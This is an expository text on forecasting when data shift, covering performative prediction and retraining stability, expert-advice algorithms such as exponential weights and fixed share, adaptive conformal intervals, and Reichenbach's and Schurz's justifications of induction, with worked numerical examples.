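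Extrapolating from the last two estimates removes the lag but multiplies the noise variance by five, so it beats using the latest estimate only if the parameter moves by more than two standard errors per period. Averaging the two estimates beats using the latest one only if the parameter moves by less than about 0.63 standard errors per period. Between these limits, the latest estimate is best.

Neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, so the difference between two separately trained models may reflect their random starting points rather than a change in the world. Starting each update from the previous parameters reduces this problem, and it improved every method that Madaan and colleagues tried. But the parameters grew larger with each update, which may be why shrinking them sometimes helped.

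Madaan and colleagues point out that earlier work reporting successful extrapolation used data from the future period. They conclude that progress depends less on new algorithms than on stating how the data are likely to change. Their evidence supports this conclusion for models with up to 770 million parameters.

### Predictions that change the outcome

All these methods treat change as coming from outside the model, but a model can also cause the change. The Lucas critique, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that past statistical relations may not predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. For instance, in past data, inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. A government that raised inflation to create jobs could not rely on this relation, since firms and workers would come to expect the higher prices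 and adjust to them.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, a route recommended as the fastest can become congested because many drivers take it.

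A test on historical data cannot reveal these effects if nobody was acting on the model's predictions when the data were generated. Even with perfect records and a correct split by date, the bank's test would measure only how well the model predicts defaults at the old interest rates.

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once it is in use. Its performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

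PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where the example z comes from D(θ).

The parameters therefore affect the risk twice, through the predictions and through the data.

A numerical case, adapted from one of their examples, shows what happens with repeated retraining. A video site predicts whether viewers will finish a video. Half its videos are of a popular kind and half are not. If the site gave every video a prediction of 50%, viewers would finish 70% of the popular kind and 30% of the other. But the site promotes videos with high predictions, and each percentage point above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the actual rate. (Each point below 50% subtracts as much.)

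A model trained on the original data predicts 70% for the popular kind. Once the model is in use, the actual rate becomes 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 75%. Retraining raises the prediction to 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%, and so on. The prediction and the actual rate meet at 76.7%, where further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that result from its use.

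A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. Here the lowest risk comes from predicting 90% for the popular kind and 10% for the other. The actual rates are then 80% and 20%, so each prediction is ten points too extreme. The average squared error is still only 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because the predictions have made viewers' behaviour easier to predict. For the bank, the equivalent would be overstating some applicants' risk and thereby causing more of them to default. A low loss after deployment can therefore be a sign of harm, and minimizing performative risk is a questionable goal when the outcome matters to the people concerned.

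### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a larger γ means the best parameters shift less when the data change. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example the factor is 0.25, and four rounds remove more than 99% of the distance. With a factor of 0.95, that would take 90 rounds.

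If feedback is weak, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest performative risk. With stronger feedback it may not be, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

Retraining may also never settle on one model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, much as drivers avoid a road when congestion is forecast. A model that predicts 1 leads to the outcome 0, so retraining gives a model that predicts 0, which leads to the outcome 1, and the cycle repeats.

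Such jumps are common. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that they occur whenever people act only above a threshold, as when doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. The condition for convergence then fails, and a stable model may not exist.

The proposed solution is to choose at random between several models each time. In the road example, the site could predict 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes would then be 0 and 1 equally often, and no fixed prediction would have a noticeably lower squared error. A stable mixture always exists, but here it amounts to predicting about 50% every day, which doesn't help drivers.

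Finding the mixture requires deploying many models to observe how people respond. Farina and Perdomo's method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d × log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better when a is small. They also note that a large platform may be able to deploy only a few dozen models a year. At that rate, a model with 100 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01 would take more than ten years, since the formula gives about 460 deployments before any constant factors.

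Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about ordinary retraining. In his simplest model, the average outcome for an item is q + b × (prediction), where q is a part that does not depend on predictions, such as the quality of a video, and b is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

new prediction = (q + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ),

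which converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With q = 1, b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions run 1, 2.5, 4.75 and upwards without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 makes them settle at 2. The actual outcome is then 4, so the prediction is far too low, but if b is the same for every item, the predictions still rank the items by quality.

A worse item can rank above a better one if it benefits more from promotion. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video with quality q = 1 and susceptibility to promotion b = 0.2 settles at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, while the prediction for a slightly worse video with q = 0.9 and b = 0.5 settles at 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Hardt's analysis covers such differences and shows that retraining still converges, but to predictions that mix quality with susceptibility to promotion.

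Two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate the feedback in this model. In the video example, the prediction rose by 5 points and then by 1.25, and dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.25. The site could then move straight to the stable prediction, 70 + 5/(1 − 0.25) = 76.7%. As Hardt notes, this calculation fails if the data are also changing for other reasons, which is usual for models trained on dated records.

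The same feedback arises when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a tenth of each generation's training text comes from people and the rest from the previous model. If every model reproduced its training distribution exactly, the gap between model text and human text would shrink by 10% per generation, to about 12% of its original size after twenty generations. But real models learn from finite samples, so rare expressions can disappear. Researchers have found that repeated training on generated text can degrade a model badly, which is called model collapse, and that keeping or adding human text can prevent it.

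### Missing outcomes

Proofs that repeated retraining converges to a stable model usually assume that the developer observes everyone's outcomes, but a lender learns whether a borrower defaults only if it approves the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on the observed cases alone can distort the updates and undermine convergence. For example, a lender might reject everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. If a small early sample leads it to estimate one group's risk at 25% when the true risk is 10%, it will reject the whole group and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject gives the lender those outcomes, though it also leads to some extra defaults.

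The people whose outcomes are available may also respond to a model's predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developers learn about future users from existing ones, when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model appears accurate on existing users but fails on new ones. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on this error and find that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less its developers can learn about the world from the resulting data.

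## Guarantees that do not require a stationary world

Retraining works well only if the data change as expected. Some forecasting algorithms have guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one designed to defeat them. These guarantees are weaker. They limit how much worse a forecaster does than the best of several methods, or how often its prediction intervals miss on average, but they do not ensure that any one forecast is accurate.

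### Prediction with expert advice

In prediction with expert advice, a forecaster has N prediction methods, called "experts". For electricity demand, these might include a model trained on the last month, a model trained on the last five years, and a rule that repeats last week's values. In each round, every method makes a prediction and the forecaster combines them into one. Once the outcome is known, each prediction is assigned a loss between 0 and 1. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the method with the lowest total.

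In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg explains how the obvious strategy of copying whichever method has done best so far can fail. Suppose one method always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. If each outcome is the opposite of the current leader's prediction, the forecaster is wrong every time, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. An opponent can do the same to any fixed strategy that has to answer 0 or 1. If the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, a forecaster who can predict 0.5 loses only half a point per round.

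The exponential-weights algorithm hedges in this way. If Lᵢ is the total loss of method i so far, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / [exp(−ηL₁) + … + exp(−ηL_N)],

and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the methods' predictions. The learning rate η sets how strongly past losses affect the weights. With η = 0.136, a method with a total loss 10 points higher than another's has about a quarter of its weight, and one with a total 50 points higher has about a thousandth.

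The usual proof tracks the sum W = exp(−ηL₁) + … + exp(−ηL_N). *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) adapts this proof to methods that make predictions only some of the time.

1. W starts at N and can never be smaller than the best method's own term, exp(−ηL_best). Over all rounds, ln W therefore falls by at most ln N + ηL_best.
2. In each round, ln W falls by at least η times the methods' weighted average loss, minus η²/8. (This is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for losses between 0 and 1.)
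3. If the loss is convex, as absolute and squared errors are, the loss of an average prediction is no higher than the average of the losses. The forecaster's own loss is therefore at most the weighted average in step 2.
4. Adding up T rounds gives η × (forecaster's total loss) − η²T/8 ≤ ln N + ηL_best.

Dividing by η shows that the regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8. This is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals

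√(T ln N / 2).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is 107, or 0.011 per round. Increasing the pool to 1,000 methods raises the bound for 1,000 rounds only to 59. The forecaster does not need to know T in advance. It can use a learning rate that falls over time, for which *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N), or 48 in the first example. For log loss, the total regret never exceeds ln N, about 2.3 for ten methods, however many rounds there are. The reasoning is the same as for Solomonoff induction, with ten equally weighted methods in place of all programs.

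The proof makes no assumption about the outcomes, but it guarantees a low loss only if someone has put a good method in the pool. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. If the pool contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the forecaster's loss over 1,000 days will be about 500. If it contains ten methods, including "0 on odd days, 1 on even days", the expected loss is at most 200 + 34 = 234.

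Regret also compares methods only on the outcomes that occurred. If drivers respond to a traffic forecast, low regret does not show that the roads would have been just as congested under a different forecast.

### When the best method changes

Low regret against the best single method can be a weak guarantee if no single method stays good. Suppose method A is always right for 500 rounds and always wrong for the next 500, while method B does the opposite. Both have a total loss of 500, so a forecaster with a loss of 500 has no regret, although switching once from A to B would have avoided every error. Exponential weights would also have a loss of about 500, because B's weight is almost zero by round 500 and does not equal A's until round 1,000, when the two methods' total losses are equal.

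Tracking regret, also called dynamic regret, compares the forecaster with the best sequence of methods that switches at most S times. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) notes that S = 0 gives ordinary regret, and that finding the best sequence in hindsight takes time proportional to T × N × S.

Fixed share, an algorithm that Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, adds one step to exponential weights. After each round, it takes a small share of each method's weight and redistributes it equally, so no method's weight can fall to almost nothing. In the example, with a share of 0.1% and a learning rate of 0.27, B's weight overtakes A's about 20 rounds after the change, and the forecaster's total loss is about 26 instead of 500.

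The bound √(T ln N / 2) also covers switching between methods if each switching sequence is treated as a method in its own right, but the bound becomes larger. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ sequences with exactly five switches. Using that number as N gives a bound of 147, compared with 34 for no switches. Fixed share has a guarantee of the same kind but stores only one weight per method. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives a bound proportional to √(ST ln(NT/S)), where S now counts the stretches between switches.

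The guarantee weakens as changes become more frequent. With 100 switches in 1,000 rounds, the same calculation gives a bound of about 520, more than half the largest possible loss. The bound holds for every sequence, but low tracking regret depends on the best method staying the same for a while. *Online Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2013) points out another drawback of fixed share, that the forecaster has to set a limit on the number of switches in advance.

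### Adaptive conformal inference

Many forecasts are intervals, such as "demand will be between 460 and 540 megawatts". Conformal prediction builds these intervals from a model's past errors. Suppose a forecaster has 99 errors from data the model was not trained on, and the 90th smallest is 40 megawatts. If the old errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. An interval of 40 megawatts on either side of the prediction then has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the distribution shifts, that chance may be much lower.

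Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, and let errₜ be 1 if the interval misses at time t and 0 if it does not. The method keeps a working level αₜ, builds each interval from the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, and then updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a 10% target and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A success raises the level by 0.001, which narrows the next interval slightly, so nine successes cancel one miss.

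For any sequence of outcomes, the average miss rate after T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 10%, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.91 points after 10,000. The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Because every miss beyond the target rate pushes the level down, the number of excess misses is limited too.

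A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is one percentage point, but a single miss moves the level from 10% to 1%, and a second miss makes the interval infinite. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard financial model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. On the four stocks they show in detail, the adaptive intervals' coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if misses were random and independent. The coverage of intervals with a fixed level strayed much further from 90%, and those intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose these four stocks because the fixed level had clearly failed on them, so the results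 shown exaggerate the typical benefit, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

The update uses each outcome before the next prediction. The lender who waits 90 days for outcomes could not apply it in this form.

### Long failures within a good average

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. Suppose electricity demand is so calm that the adaptive intervals contain the true value for 500 days in a row. The level rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the intervals shrink until they cover only 40% of the errors on record. If demand then becomes volatile, when people most need the intervals, they can miss on 67 consecutive days before the level falls below 0. The miss rate over all 567 days is still 11.8%, close to the target.

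A forecaster can achieve the target average coverage without using any data. An infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth give exactly 90% coverage. For this reason, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, measure the gap between the target and the chance of coverage given the past data at each date, then add up the gaps. Over 1,000 days, this forecaster has a gap of 0.1 on 900 days and 0.9 on 100 days, for a total of 180.

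Their own algorithm tests for drift and discards old errors when it detects a change. They prove that its total gap is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible, for both sudden changes and gradual drift. Their result about each date is stronger than that of Gibbs and Candès, but it requires the data at different dates to be independent, which Gibbs and Candès did not need to assume. Hourly electricity demand, for example, does not meet this requirement.

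Strict control of the average miss rate can also make the intervals worse when the data are stable. If every interval has exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 independent rounds and 300 over a million. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 keeps the number of misses within 91 of the target, however long it runs. Over a million rounds, it therefore has to widen and narrow good intervals to offset chance variation in the number of misses.

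*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this disadvantage is avoidable. Suppose the average miss rate over T rounds must stay within a constant times T^−β of the target on every sequence, so a larger β is stricter. On i.i.d. data, the smallest total gap that any algorithm can guarantee grows as √T if β is at most 1/2, the same rate as for ordinary conformal prediction. If β is above 1/2, it grows faster, as T^β. The paper's algorithm achieves these rates by using ordinary conformal intervals and overriding them only when the average miss rate is about to leave the allowed range. For adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps, the gap at β = 1/2 grows as T^0.75 instead of √T. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 instead of 100 at 10,000 rounds.

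The looser limit has a drawback for a forecaster who expects change. With β = 1/2 and a constant of 1, it allows 100 excess misses by round 10,000, enough for more than 100 consecutive days of misses. Which limit is better depends on whether the forecaster is more worried about shifts or about unstable intervals in normal times.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds a related increase in the size of the prediction sets. The unavoidable excess size grows as log T, T^(1/3) or √T, depending on when one evaluates performance. These results also assume stable conditions, and extending them to drifting data is an open problem.

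### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

Guarantees that compare a method with its rivals, and assume nothing about the world, resemble the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that people should use it anyway because it will succeed if any method does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

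Reichenbach's inductive rule estimates an event's long-run frequency as its observed frequency to date. This estimate will eventually get close to the limit if the frequency settles at one, and no method can find a limit if it never settles.

This argument gives no reason to trust the rule in the short run, because infinitely many other rules also reach the limit, including ones that give absurd estimates for the first million observations. Reichenbach also compared induction to a fisherman casting a net in unknown waters, who may as well try. The philosopher Marc Lange replies that this assumes trying does no harm, but acting on a bad forecast can be worse than making none.

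The most damaging objection is that a sequence can be predictable without having a long-run frequency. In the earlier sequence, where two values alternate in ever-longer blocks, a forecaster who repeats the last value makes only about 13 errors in the first million outcomes. Reichenbach replied to a similar objection, about a clairvoyant, that induction would reveal the clairvoyant's success. He was right, but his reply applies induction to the records of methods instead of to events, and he never developed the idea.

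### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz did develop it. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, summarizes his argument in two steps:

1. Meta-induction means weighting prediction methods by their past success, as exponential weights do. The regret bound proves, without assuming that nature is uniform, that this does nearly as well as the best available method on any sequence of events.
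2. So far, inductive methods, such as those of science, have predicted better than non-inductive ones, such as clairvoyance. Meta-induction therefore favours them, and people are justified in continuing to use them.

The second step appeals to induction's track record, an argument Hume had ruled out as circular. Schurz argues that it is no longer circular because a theorem now supports following track records.

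The theorem is sound, but it shows only that meta-induction is close to the best method in its pool. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, every method does badly, including meta-induction. Schurz accepts that an optimal method can still perform badly. Because the bound is relative to the pool, it does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern average performance over all possible histories.

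Meta-induction can be optimal without being reliable, as the case of Russell's chicken shows. Suppose every method in the chicken's pool predicts food on day 101, the day the chicken dies. Meta-induction also predicts food, and its regret that day is zero because no method in the pool did better. Adding a method that predicts death every day would hardly help, because after 100 wrong predictions it would have almost no weight.

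People keep inventing new prediction methods, so the pool grows. Sterkenburg (2019), in a follow-up paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, argues that the guarantee also has to hold for a growing pool. In response, Schurz's *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the theorem to pools that grow less than exponentially with time. The regret bound per round, √(ln N / 2T) for N methods after T rounds, shows why this condition matters. With a million methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.083, which is still informative. A pool of every possible sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions must include a perfect one, but it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members and the bound is 0.59, worse than always predicting 0.5. Schurz's extension is enough for the methods people actually invent, but no extension can cover every conceivable method.

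### From track records to science

The second step requires science to have more than a narrow lead because, as Sterkenburg points out, many weak rivals can together outweigh the strongest method. Suppose science has nine rivals with equal average losses over 1,000 predictions, and η = 0.136. If its average loss is 0.05 lower than theirs, it ends up with 99% of the weight, and meta-induction's predictions are almost exactly the same as those of science. If the difference is only 0.01, science ends up with 30% of the weight, and the nine rivals can together outweigh it. Sterkenburg thinks that science may have a large enough lead, but calls this a very strong empirical claim.

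He also objects that the argument justifies following science only for now. If another method began to predict better, meta-induction would shift towards it, so the theorem supports relying on science for the next prediction but not as a permanent policy. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also disputes the move from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

Schurz separates two versions of the "for now" objection. The first is that future evidence could overturn the justification. He replies that this is true of every scientific theory, which seems fair. The second is that the theorem covers only the next event, while people also rely on induction for the distant future. Schurz considers this a real challenge. He proposes scoring methods on distant events as well, including past events that nobody used to design the methods, such as the dates of ice ages. He argues that if the successful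 methods treat the order of events as irrelevant across many varied tests, people are justified in believing that the events are exchangeable. He concedes that laws meant to hold forever need support from other principles.

All these tests use past events, so Goodman's riddle still applies. If the pool contains only a method that predicts green emeralds and one that predicts grue emeralds, they have identical records and get equal weight, and the forecast for the first emerald of 2030 is 50% green. Schurz would leave artificial methods like the second out of the pool because they are complicated and arbitrary. That is sensible, but it requires a judgement about which regularities to project that does not follow from the regret bound.
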